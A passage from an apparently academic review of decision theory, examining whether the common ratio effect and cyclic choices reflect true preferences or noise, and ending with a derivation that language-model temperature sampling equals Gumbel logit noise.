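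Kahneman and Tversky's 35 percent is well below the logit limit and somewhat below the limit for constant Fechner noise. But it is above the most lenient limit, so someone willing to accept the strange group could still defend expected utility.

Random error cannot explain some later results. In a 2019 experiment by Leland and colleagues, 137 people chose between $30 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $40, and then between a 5 percent chance of $30 and a 4 percent chance of $40. The share choosing the safer option fell from 93 to 31 percent. Even the most lenient limit for expected utility with random error allows a fall only to 43 percent, and the difference between 43 and 31 is too large to be chance. But when people saw the same gambles described as frequencies, the share fell only to 68 percent. Much of the effect in this experiment therefore came from how people read small probabilities,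 not from random error or a stable taste for certainty.

### How often experiments find the effect

Loomes (2005) warned in *Modelling the Stochastic Component of Behaviour in Experiments* that researchers were giving too little thought to noise when they interpreted such data. Under Fechner noise, for example, choosing the safer option significantly less often in the scaled-down pair is no reason to reject expected utility.

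In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) collected 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 sets of answers. They left out Kahneman and Tversky's experiment because the raw data are lost. They found the effect in 85 designs (59 percent), no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15. Echenique and Tserenjigmid write that the survey found evidence consistent with the effect in 78 percent of the 143 studies. That is close to their own calculation that the safer option became less popular, if only slightly, in 79 percent of the designs. The survey's 59 percent is the better summary because it includes only differences that a statistical test could distinguish from chance.

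However, that test can't distinguish noise from preference. It compares the number of people who switched from the safer option to the riskier one with the number who switched the other way, and the difference between those numbers is the change in how many people chose the safer option. The 59 percent is therefore open to Loomes's objection.

The survey found the effect more often when the experimenter cut the chances by a larger factor, when the smaller prize was close to the larger one, when the gambles appeared as simple probabilities, and when the prizes were large but hypothetical. Fechner noise predicts the first two results, since a larger cut leaves a smaller difference in expected utility, and most people prefer the safer option before the cut when its sure prize is close to the larger one. If most people prefer the gamble before the cut, Fechner noise predicts the reverse effect.

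Blavatskyy saw the effect reverse in this way in a 2010 experiment. He offered 93 people a choice between a 75 percent chance of winning $40 and a smaller sum for sure, then divided both probabilities by three. When the sure sum was $35, 14 people switched from the safer option to the riskier one and six switched the other way. When it was $20, 12 people switched to the riskier option and 36 to the safer one, which raised the safer option's share from 26 to 52 percent. A theory in which everyone overvalues certainty would not predict that rise.

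### Whether independent noise is a fair version of expected utility

Echenique and Tserenjigmid think that researchers should not treat a model with independent noise on each lottery as the random version of expected utility. In their example, a person gets a utility of 8 from $10 and 12 from $30, and the noise on each option is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A 90 percent chance of $30 is worth 10.8 to this person, which is 2.8 more than $10 for sure. The noise can close a gap of at most 2, so they never choose the $10. When both chances are divided by four, the gap shrinks to 0.7, and they choose the $10 option 21 percent of the time. These choices obey no version of the independence axiom, which expected utility is built on, so the model seems a poor representation of the theory.

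The objection is weaker if the noise comes from misjudgment rather than changes in taste. Economists routinely accept this interpretation in other work, and it would be odd to reject it only when it helps expected utility. But the evidence is mostly against the assumption that people's noise stays constant when their chances of winning shrink. The constant-noise model predicts that people will choose dominated options far more often than they do, and Butler and colleagues found that the noise around an option depends on what people compare it with. Loomes and Pogrebna varied the sure sum and found that noise of this kind could not explain most people's departures from independence.

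So a fall from 80 to 59 percent doesn't refute expected utility, but a researcher can't dismiss it as Fechner noise without checking the noise, for example by using lower sure sums, as Loomes and Pogrebna did.

### Asking for valuations instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking people what gambles were worth to them. In one task, for example, people stated the sure amount they valued as much as an 80 percent chance of $30. A matching task multiplied both probabilities by 0.2, so people stated the amount that would make a 20 percent chance of winning it as good as a 16 percent chance of $30. An expected utility maximizer without noise gives the same amount in both tasks. Someone with a genuine common ratio preference gives a larger amount in the second, because they like the safer option less once it is no longer certain.

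If noise is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it, the second amount should exceed the first about as often as it falls below it, even if the second task is much noisier. In a choice experiment, by contrast, more noise always moves the percentages towards 50.

Nine hundred people took part online. Each person saw one ratio (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) and valued gambles with five different chances of winning, from 10 to 90 percent. In a second set of tasks, the sure amount was fixed and they stated the larger prize that would make the gamble equally good. Together, the tasks produced 30 comparisons. Significantly more people leaned towards the common ratio effect than away from it in five comparisons, and significantly more leaned away from it in 11. The other 14 showed no significant difference. McGranaghan and colleagues concluded that people have no systematic common ratio preference.

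They also estimated prospect theory from the valuations of the sure amounts. It predicted that people would state $3 to $9 more in the second task than in the first, depending on the gamble. The average gaps between the two tasks ranged from $2.05 in the opposite direction to $1 in the predicted direction.

The five favorable comparisons all involved at least a 50 percent chance of the large prize and a ratio of 0.2 or 0.4. The closest match to Kahneman and Tversky's question was an 80 percent chance with a ratio of 0.2, where the effect appeared in both sets of tasks, by 140 people to 104 in one and by 174 to 79 in the other. These valuations are evidence against a general preference of this kind, but they support Kahneman and Tversky's result on the question closest to theirs.

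The same people later made choices between the gambles, with different groups facing different sure amounts. When the gamble was an 80 percent chance of $30 and the ratio was 0.2, they chose as follows:

| Sure amount | Chose it over the gamble | Chose the safer option after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 10% | 15% |
| $12 | 32% | 14% |
| $16 | 33% | 26% |
| $20 | 65% | 41% |

If people had similar tastes and independent noise, the first three shares would have risen towards 50 percent. Only the first rose, and only slightly. The groups had between 67 and 81 people, so a single row is weak evidence, but the fall at $12 is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

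### Objections to the valuation tests

A researcher can analyze the valuations by comparing averages or by counting how many people gave the larger amount in each task. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that both methods can mislead if noise affects utility rather than money.

Averages can mislead because the utility function is curved. Suppose utility is the square root of money, a gamble is worth 4 units, and noise adds or subtracts 1 unit with equal probability. Without noise the person would state $16, but with it they state either $9 or $25, averaging $17. If the experimenter halves both chances, differences in utility also halve, so the same noise now shifts the answer by 2 units. The person then states either $4 or $36, averaging $20. They obey expected utility apart from the noise, yet their average rises by $3, which looks like a common ratio preference.

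For a risk-averse person with constant noise, this bias is towards finding the effect, as McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix, so it can't explain why the average sure amounts showed so little of it. When people state the larger prize instead, the same curvature inflates the prize in the scaled-down task and works against the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that an expected utility maximizer could produce any two averages, but to get a lower average in the scaled-down task, they need larger noise in the original task, which is the opposite of what the standard Fechner argument assumes.

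Counting people avoids the curvature problem, because squaring the amounts doesn't change which one is larger. The count can still mislead if the errors in the two tasks are related in an unusual way. Suppose one error is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10 and the other anywhere from −5 to 5. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show how to link them so that the first is a little above the second three-quarters of the time and far below it the rest of the time. Both errors are symmetric around zero, yet a count of people would show a strong tendency in one direction. The proof establishes that such noise is possible, but to explain the 2024 results, the noise would have to hide the effect in most comparisons while leaving it visible in the classic ones.

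A simpler objection is that people may use different methods to choose and to price. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, gave people the same lotteries in all three tasks. The most common choices showed the common ratio effect, while the most common prices were those of someone maximizing average winnings. If people attend to certainty when choosing but calculate averages when pricing, the effect could be genuine in their choices and still be absent from their prices.

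### Asking whether the majority choice flips

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a choice-based test that counts a violation only if the safer option wins a majority in the first pair and loses it in the second. Cutting both chances by the same factor shrinks the difference in expected utility but never changes its sign. The majority choice must therefore be the same in both pairs in any model where a person picks the option with the higher expected utility at least half the time. This holds for constant Fechner noise and for noise that varies between pairs. It also holds for random expected utility, where the choice probability is the same in both pairs.

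By this test, 41 percent of the 143 designs in the survey show the common ratio effect and 7 percent show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, both figures are 10 percent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid conclude that the effect is real and common in the earlier literature, and they attribute its lower rate in the newer data mainly to the choice of questions.

The detailed results support that explanation. McGranaghan and colleagues' appendix lists 60 pairs of questions in which they varied the sure amount, and an average over all 60 hides two opposite patterns. Counting exact ties, the majority flipped towards the common ratio effect in five pairs and the other way in five. In the first five, the gamble always had an 80 or 90 percent chance of $30, and the sure amount was a little over 80 percent of the gamble's average payoff. In the other five, the chance was 20 or 50 percent.

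Even a person who clearly distorts probabilities will reverse their preference on few common ratio questions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested one set of prospect theory preferences on all 3,645 questions that can be made from whole-dollar prizes up to $10 and probabilities and ratios in steps of 0.1. The preference reversed in only 383, or 10.5 percent, and in all of these the sure amount was within 20 percent of the gamble's average payoff. A low number of reversals over a broad range of questions is therefore weak evidence for expected utility.

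The majority test can be powerful when the questions are well chosen. In another simulation, a noisy chooser with similar preferences chose between $12 for sure and an even chance of $30, with a common ratio of 0.2. With 100 choices per question, the majority test correctly rejected expected utility in 9,727 of 10,000 runs. McGranaghan and colleagues' most lenient limit for groups led to rejection in only three. Because that limit permits almost any data, staying within it isn't evidence that expected utility is true.

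But the majority test misses many real violations, because it detects only falls that cross 50 percent. Someone whose choice probability drops from 95 to 55 percent passes, although expected utility with either random preferences or trembles rules out such a drop. The test's power also falls sharply if the experimenter requires the majorities to be statistically significant. Suppose the true shares choosing the safer option are 80 and 45 percent, and 100 people answer each question. A test for equal shares would almost certainly detect the difference, but the chance of finding a significant majority against the safer option in the second pair is only about 24 percent.

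Echenique and Tserenjigmid's figure of 41 percent doesn't require significant majorities, so it avoids this loss of power but also counts accidental flips. Suppose everyone in an experiment is an expected utility maximizer with logit noise who takes the sure sum 57 percent of the time. When both chances of winning are cut to a quarter, they take the safer option 52 percent of the time. With 100 people, close to the survey's average of 104, the observed majority will flip towards the common ratio effect about 30 percent of the time and the other way about 4 percent of the time. These numbers are not far from the survey's 41 and 7 percent. Many of the real designs had much larger changes than this, so accidents can't explain all of the flips, but the asymmetry between 41 and 7 is not by itself evidence of a preference.

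Differences between people also complicate the test, because the proof that majorities can't flip applies only to one person or to people with the same preference. A group with mixed tastes can flip without anyone violating expected utility, as in the earlier example of a fall from 54 to 48 percent. Under logit noise, when the probabilities are cut to a quarter, a mixed group can flip only if the sure sum's share starts below about 71 percent. The average share in the survey was 67 percent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that pooled choices are useful only if people share some preference, and that a majority is then the natural sign of it. That is a reasonable rule for describing a group, but it doesn't show that any member violates expected utility.

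### Using response times to identify preferences

Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed groups by asking each person the same questions many times. In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) did this with 115 students in Zurich. They also recorded how long each answer took so they could infer preferences without assuming a particular distribution of noise.

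A person's majority choice can differ from their true preference if the noise is lopsided. Someone may value the gamble more but make frequent small errors in favor of the sure sum and rare large errors in favor of the gamble. The errors average zero, but the person usually takes the sure sum. Response times can reveal this because people answer faster when one option seems much better than the other. This person would choose the sure sum slowly and the gamble quickly.

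The method, which comes from *Time will tell*, requires the more frequent choice to stay ahead at every speed. Let X(t) be the share of all the person's answers that were for x and took no longer than t, and let Y(t) be the same share for y. The data reveal a preference for x if

X(t) ≥ Y(t)

for every t, with a strict inequality for some t. In a raw count, this means ranking the person's answers from fastest to slowest and checking that the answers for x never fall behind. If someone chose the sure sum eight times out of 11 but gave their fastest answer for the gamble, the count would fail at once, and the researcher would draw no conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used smoothed distributions instead of raw counts.

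If the condition holds, x has the higher utility in every model that fits the person's choices and response times, within a broad family that includes Fechner models, trembles and models in which risk aversion varies from choice to choice. The noise may differ between pairs, so the researcher need not assume that it stays constant when the probabilities shrink.

Each student saw 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times, in shuffled order. One pair offered 16 francs for sure or an 80 percent chance of 21 francs. Its scaled-down version offered a 25 percent chance of 16 francs or a 20 percent chance of 21 francs. Every student was inconsistent at least once. On average, the method identified a preference in 89 percent of the 12 pairs the researchers needed for their tests.

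The three common ratio tests covered only students with an identified preference in both pairs. Between 9 and 14 percent of them preferred the riskier option when the sure sum was available, compared with 52 to 65 percent in the scaled-down pairs. These figures imply that at least 31 to 44 percent of all 115 students, depending on the test, preferred the sure sum in the first pair and the riskier option in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that choice frequencies alone had not established the effect, but conclude that noise can't explain these reversals.

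The theorem concerns true distributions, but 11 answers give only a rough estimate of one. Suppose the logit chooser from the start of this section, whose choice probability falls from 80 to 59 percent, has response times unrelated to their answers. In a raw count, this person would satisfy the condition for the sure sum in the first pair about 75 percent of the time. In the second pair, they would satisfy the condition for the riskier option by chance about 11 percent of the time. Both would happen together in roughly 8 percent of cases, producing a false common ratio reversal. Chance could therefore account for some of the reversals in Zurich, but not most.

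Response times may also depend on more than strength of preference. A sure sum is easier to read than a gamble, and someone who chooses it quickly for that reason would appear to prefer it more strongly than they do. This could affect the pairs with a sure sum, but not the scaled-down pairs, where the students' preference for the riskier option is the more surprising half of the result.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use their method to question the valuation tests. If noise is symmetric, the response-time condition must hold for one option or the other. It failed in about 10 percent of cases in this experiment and in 23 to 43 percent in three other data sets. Some of these failures must be due to small samples. But if choice noise is often asymmetric, there is little reason to assume that valuation noise is symmetric, and counting who gave the larger amount depends on that assumption.

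### Where the effect appears

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) moved closer to their critics' conclusion in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, which reports a later experiment with 2,102 people. They again relied mainly on valuations and used 20 combinations of chances and ratios. Near the classic values, people did show a common ratio preference. It grew as the ratio became smaller and disappeared at the two largest ratios. The same people's choices followed this pattern on average. The researchers had used a pilot study to pick questions on which noise would push some results up and others down, so that it would roughly cancel out.

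In this experiment, people stated the larger prize, so curvature and constant noise would have tended to hide the effect in the averages, which makes the positive result more convincing. The result also fits the Zurich data, since all of these researchers now find the effect when the gamble has a high chance of winning and the cut is large. They still disagree about the earlier choice experiments. McGranaghan and colleagues continue to think paired choices are open to bias, while Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider a flipped majority good evidence and the valuations less reliable.

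Choices other than common ratio questions can also reveal a violation. The 2026 experiment included a third option made by mixing the first two. For example, people compared $27 for sure with a gamble that had a 90 percent chance of paying $35. They also compared the $27 with a mixture that gave them a 90 percent chance of the $27 and a 10 percent chance of playing the gamble, which amounts to a 90 percent chance of $27 and a 9 percent chance of $35. Under expected utility, the mixture's value must lie between the values of the other two options, so anyone who prefers the sure $27 to the gamble must also prefer it to the mixture. Across most of the questions, people were more willing to give up the sure sum for the mixture than for the gamble itself. Constant noise would again have tended to hide this pattern in the averages. Someone who shows no common ratio effect may therefore still violate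 the independence axiom, and an experimenter who asks only about scaled-down chances would miss this.

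## When cyclic choices show intransitive preferences

Most theories that economists proposed to replace expected utility give up independence but keep transitivity, because they still assign each option a single value. Evidence of intransitive preferences would count against nearly all of them. But people with transitive preferences can also choose in cycles, either by making errors or by switching between rankings, so an experimenter who observes a cycle has to rule out both.

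### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles. He started from a decision rule called a lexicographic semiorder, in which the chooser ignores small differences on the most important attribute. Suppose an employer hires the applicant with the higher IQ score, or the more experienced one if the scores are within 3 points of each other. Applicant a has a score of 120 and six years of experience, b has 123 and four years, and c has 126 and two years. The employer picks a over b and b over c for their experience, but c over a for the higher score.

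Tversky built five gambles that might tempt people to choose this way:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made neighboring chances hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when comparing neighboring gambles and by the chance of winning when comparing a with e.

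Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, and eight of them chose roughly as he expected. These eight chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a student chose it more than half the time, and he tested whether these preferences satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Six of the eight students violated it, all in the direction he had predicted, and five of the violations were significant by his statistical test. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time.

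Afterwards, one of the students described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were nearly certain their preferences obeyed it.

Tversky looked for these cycles in new answers from the students, so the screening did not create them. But six out of eight is weak evidence of how common such cycles are in general. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

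People can choose in cycles without ignoring any information. Tversky also considered a chooser who compares the options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages. Suppose each step up in prize is worth 2 points, while an advantage in the chance of winning is worth the square of the number of steps. Between neighbors, the option with the higher prize wins by 2 points to 1, but e beats a, which is four steps away, by 16 to 8. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitivity only if the points are proportional to the felt difference on every attribute.

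He found similar behavior when students picked between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He again selected students in a first session, 15 out of 36, and gave each a set of applicants tailored to their earlier answers. Their choices formed cycles in 31 percent of triples, compared with the 20 percent he expected under weak stochastic transitivity. When shown his own cycles, one student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But he also thought the rule behind them was a reasonable way to choose.

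### Testing for a mixture of rankings

A majority cycle doesn't show that a person ever held an intransitive preference, as the example of the three job offers showed. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) therefore tested the triangle inequality. Five gambles give 20 such inequalities, and the student who chose a over e only 15 percent of the time broke six of them. For example, he chose a over d 45 percent of the time and d over e 85 percent, and 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 is 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But with only 20 answers per pair, violations as large as his would arise by chance about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students had statistically significant violations, and another's fell just short of significance.

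The following mixture shows how transitive rankings could come close to this student's answers:

| Ranking, best to worst | Weight |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 25% |
| b, c, d, e, a | 25% |
| c, d, e, a, b | 15% |
| d, e, a, b, c | 20% |
| e, a, b, c, d | 15% |

This mixture reproduces the student's choices between neighbors exactly and comes within 10 percentage points on every other pair, a difference of at most two answers out of 20. But its third ranking is peculiar, because it puts the $4.50 gamble first and yet places the $5.00 gamble above the $4.75 one. An expected utility maximizer with the standard utility function and an r between 0 and 1 would never rank the gambles this way, because for such a person the gambles get steadily worse moving away from the favorite in either direction along the list. If only r varies, such a person can't have a majority cycle among these gambles.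 Passing the triangle test therefore means only that some mixture of rankings fits the choices, which needn't obey expected utility.

Most of the violations also disappear when Tversky's statistical test is corrected, even if the criterion stays the same. When choices break an inequality, the closest probabilities that obey it lie right at its limit, and the standard statistical distribution Tversky used is wrong in that case. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985, kept weak stochastic transitivity as the criterion, and also found only one significant violation among the eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction. A later Bayesian comparison of models favored Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out mixtures of rankings.

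They also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose between pairs of gambles from three sets and saw every pair 20 times. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. The second had cash gambles with equal average winnings, and the third had gift certificates for things such as coffee and movie rentals as prizes. In the two cash sets together, 12 of the 36 records broke at least one triangle inequality, but only two did so significantly, and both came from the same student. None of the gift certificate records broke the inequalities significantly.

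Two significant results in 54 tests are no more than chance would produce. This is evidence of transitivity only to the extent that the test could have detected intransitive people. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers with random choice probabilities that no mixture could produce, and the test rejected the mixture for 77 percent of them. But random probabilities often lie far outside the limits, and those of a noisy cyclic chooser may not. Suppose someone truly prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and errs on 35 percent of choices. The three choice probabilities are then 0.65 each and add up to 1.95, which is under the limit of 2, so no number of repeats would reveal the cycle. With a 15 percent error rate, the sum would be 2.55 and a long experiment would detect the cycle easily.

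Other replications are less favorable to transitivity. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six repetitions of Tversky's task and found that many individuals' choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way his attribute-by-attribute model predicts. Supporters of mixture models can reply that these are only majority cycles.

### The two tests can disagree

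Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality are logically independent, meaning that a person can pass either one and fail the other:

| | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | P(a,c) | Weak stochastic transitivity | P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Holds | 1.4 (too high) |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | 0.8 (allowed) |

Ann could have a fixed ranking but find a and c hard to compare, while Ben could be switching between transitive rankings.

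If Ann chose a over c exactly half the time, she would fail both tests. Weak stochastic transitivity counts a tie in both directions, so c would count as at least as good as a. Because a counts as better than b, she would then have to choose c over b at least half the time, but she never does.

*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), by the same three researchers, recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of individual preference. They object that it does not distinguish changing preferences from intransitive ones, or choosing an option 51 percent of the time from choosing it 99 percent of the time. Both objections are fair, but the triangle inequality leaves no room for errors, so a researcher who relied on it alone would call Ann intransitive even if she only has trouble comparing two of the options. "Transitive" therefore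 has no single meaning for random choices, and a researcher has to say whether the preference is assumed to stay fixed while the person makes errors, or to change while each version remains transitive.

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, point out that studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether preferences are transitive because they model the variability in people's choices differently. They examined each person's choices and found that different people fit different transitive models.

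One person may also combine the two kinds of randomness. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) models people who sometimes deliberate, following a fixed ranking, and otherwise choose intuitively according to Luce's strict utility. Suppose someone deliberates on 30 percent of choices, ranking a above b and b above c, but has intuitive values of 1 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. This person chooses a over b 53 percent of the time, b over c 53 percent of the time, and c over a 56 percent of the time. The majority choices form a cycle even though each way of thinking is transitive on its own.

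Failing to find a significant violation does not show that choices are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual procedure by assuming that weak stochastic transitivity fails and testing whether the data refute this. With 20 answers per pair, someone who picks the higher-ranked option 15 times on every pair would pass Toyoda's test at the 5 percent level, but someone who picks it 14 times would not, though the threshold is exact only for large samples. People who waver on many pairs could therefore pass the usual test without giving any positive evidence of transitivity.

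### Patterns that choice frequencies hide

Both tests use only the share of times a person chose each option, and Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argues that these shares can't settle the question. He gives an example in which people answer each of three questions once in every block, for 100 blocks:

| Answers within a block | First person | Second person |
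|---|---|---|
| Ranking a, b, c | 33 blocks | 0 |
| Ranking b, c, a | 34 blocks | 0 |
| Ranking c, a, b | 33 blocks | 0 |
| Cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a | 0 | 66 blocks |
| Reverse cycle | 0 | 34 blocks |
| Share choosing a over b | 66% | 66% |
| Share choosing b over c | 67% | 66% |
| Share choosing a over c | 33% | 34% |

The first person's answers are transitive in every block and the second person's in none, yet their choice shares are nearly identical, and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality. Birnbaum would therefore fit a true-and-error model to whole blocks of answers. Tversky's original records no longer exist in a form that allows this, so nobody can tell which of the two his students resembled.

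Looking at whole patterns requires much more data. Five options give 10 pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so 20 blocks would leave nearly all of them unobserved. Regenwetter and colleagues avoided this by treating every answer as an independent draw, which leaves only 10 choice probabilities to estimate. They put other questions between related pairs so that people would not remember their earlier answers.

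Birnbaum doubts that a few intervening questions make answers independent. For each student in the new experiment, he counted the matching answers in each of the 190 pairs of blocks. If answers were independent and choice probabilities stayed constant, blocks far apart would match as well as blocks close together. For 15 of the 18 students, the match got worse with distance, which has a probability of 0.004 if it is equally likely to get better or worse. Their tastes may have drifted during the experiment.

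Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the assumption with a test that counts how often a person's choice switches from one presentation of a pair to the next. Of 540 such tests on the same students, 17 (about 3 percent) were significant, no more than chance would produce. They also criticized two tests of independence that Birnbaum had proposed in 2012. In simulations with independent answers, one gave misleading probabilities in every case they tried, and the other in one case out of five. Birnbaum had applied these tests only to the gambles adapted from Tversky's. When Cha and colleagues applied the tests to the same students' choices in the other two sets, his results did not replicate.

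The failure to replicate is a good reason to doubt Birnbaum's evidence, but the switching test is a weak defense because it would miss slow drift. Suppose a person's chance of choosing one gamble rises steadily from 20 to 80 percent over 20 presentations. They would switch about 8.4 times on average, compared with 9.5 if the chance had stayed at 50 percent. The number of switches already varies by about two from person to person, so the test would rarely detect even a change this large.

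The triangle inequality still applies when preferences drift because, as Cha and colleagues note, it doesn't require constant choice probabilities. If it holds at every moment, it also holds for the average. But the significance test assumes independent answers, and answers from someone whose preferences drift provide less information than the same number of independent answers.

The two sides agree that Tversky's gambles have produced little evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave 327 people similar gambles with much larger prizes and asked each question twice. Using a true-and-error model on three of the gambles, they estimated that only 1 percent of the people were truly intransitive. Among the 183 most consistent people, 77 percent shared one transitive ranking and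 9 percent had the opposite one.

One of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment may be an exception. Choosing between neighboring gambles, this student accepted a lower chance of winning for a larger prize, taking $28.00 over $26.60 90 percent of the time, $26.60 over $25.20 85 percent of the time, and $25.20 over $23.80 80 percent of the time. But the student also took the $23.80 gamble over the $28.00 one 80 percent of the time. In a mixture of rankings, at most 10 + 15 + 20 = 45 percent of draws could put the $23.80 gamble above the $28.00 one. The triangle test still did not reject the mixture at the usual 5 percent level.

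Birnbaum found that this student gave the complete cycle in 12 of the 20 blocks. If the student had independently drawn a transitive ranking for each choice, the cycle would be expected in at most about 32 percent of blocks, and would appear in 12 or more less than 1 percent of the time. But Birnbaum picked these four gambles out of five after seeing the results, and the experiment had 18 students, so one such result could well be due to chance. More repeats with the same student would have settled whether it was.

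A low rate of cycles among Tversky's gambles does not guarantee that people are transitive elsewhere, because other gambles may produce cycles more often. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox. Suppose lottery a is equally likely to pay $2, $4 or $9, lottery b $1, $6 or $8, and lottery c $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average. If each lottery is drawn separately, a pays more than b, b more than c, and c more than a, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle without making any error. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of answers to their lotteries, even after they considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with noise.

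### How pooling people can create or hide cycles

The blocks in Birnbaum's example could also be 100 people who each answer three questions once. If a third of them held each of three transitive rankings, the majority choices could form a cycle even though no individual's preferences did. But if half have cyclic preferences in one direction and half in the other, the pooled shares are all 50 percent and satisfy every condition in this literature.

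For this reason, we can infer little about individuals from how well mixtures fit group data. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed 107 data sets that combined answers from many people. Only 12 broke the triangle inequalities, four of them significantly. This is consistent with everyone having transitive preferences, but also with a minority having cyclic preferences that the other people's answers outweigh.

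Pooling can also make easy comparisons look hard. The pooled choices in Clithero's snack experiment violated strong stochastic transitivity, so a researcher who treated the group as one typical person would conclude that people find it hard to compare a KitKat with Fruit Snacks.

Si compared this explanation with one in which tastes differ between people but each person's stay fixed. A flexible model can fit almost anything, so Si also checked how often each explanation fit randomly generated choices. The explanation based on differing tastes fit more of the real choices and fewer of the random ones. The same was true in an experiment where people judged how similar images were. Some snacks may still be harder to compare than others, but the pooled figures are not evidence of this once we allow for differences in taste.

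### Reversals between choosing and pricing

A preference reversal is also a cycle if prices reveal preferences. Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but prices the long shot at £8 and the safe bet at £6. This person seems to like the long shot as much as £8, £8 more than £6, £6 as much as the safe bet, and the safe bet more than the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, is much rarer. Many researchers took this asymmetry as proof that the reversals were not just noise.

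Noise can produce such an asymmetry, however. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's error model, a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, everyone chooses the wrong bet with probability r, and everyone gives the wrong bet the higher price with probability s. The common reversal then exceeds the rare one by

(2p − 1)(s − r).

If 70 percent of people prefer the safe bet, 10 percent of choices are wrong, and 40 percent of price comparisons are wrong, 27 percent of people will show the common reversal and 15 percent the rare one.

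Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected this model, but they had assumed that pricing errors are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* shows that this assumption may be far from true. Suppose the safe bet is a 97 percent chance of £8 and the long shot a 31 percent chance of £32, and that an inattentive person prices each bet at random between zero and its prize. The long shot then gets the higher price 87.5 percent of the time. Someone who prefers and chooses the safe bet will show the common reversal at that rate, while someone who prefers and chooses the long shot will show the rare reversal 12.5 percent of the time.

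People rarely price bets entirely at random, so this is an upper limit on the effect of careless pricing. Random preferences are a less convincing explanation. The distributions of preferences that reproduce the asymmetry are hard to justify, and they can't explain why the two kinds of reversal became about equally common in some experiments after people had practice and feedback. A more plausible distribution can explain the later results, but then the distribution itself must have changed during the experiment, not just the preferences people happened to draw from it.

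## What temperature does when a language model answers in one token

Researchers have to infer what kind of noise affects people's choices, but when a language model answers in a single token, they know part of the noise exactly because the sampling software adds it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this noise has the same form as the noise in the logit model that economists fit to human choices.

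### Sampling as Gumbel noise

Let z(i) be the logit of token i and T the temperature. The softmax function gives token i the probability

P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The software would produce exactly the same probabilities if it picked the token with the highest value of

z(i) + Tε(i),

where each ε(i) is an independent draw of Gumbel noise.

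The proof extends the earlier derivation of the logit curve from two options to a whole vocabulary. If the noise on token i is x, token i beats token j with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ exp((z(j) − z(i))/T)). Multiplying these probabilities for all the other tokens and averaging over x as before, with t = e⁻ˣ, gives

P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t Σⱼ exp((z(j) − z(i))/T)) dt = 1 / Σⱼ exp((z(j) − z(i))/T).

This is the softmax formula with the top and bottom divided by exp(z(i)/T).

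For two answers "A" and "B", the sum over the vocabulary cancels, leaving

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (z(A) − z(B)) / T.

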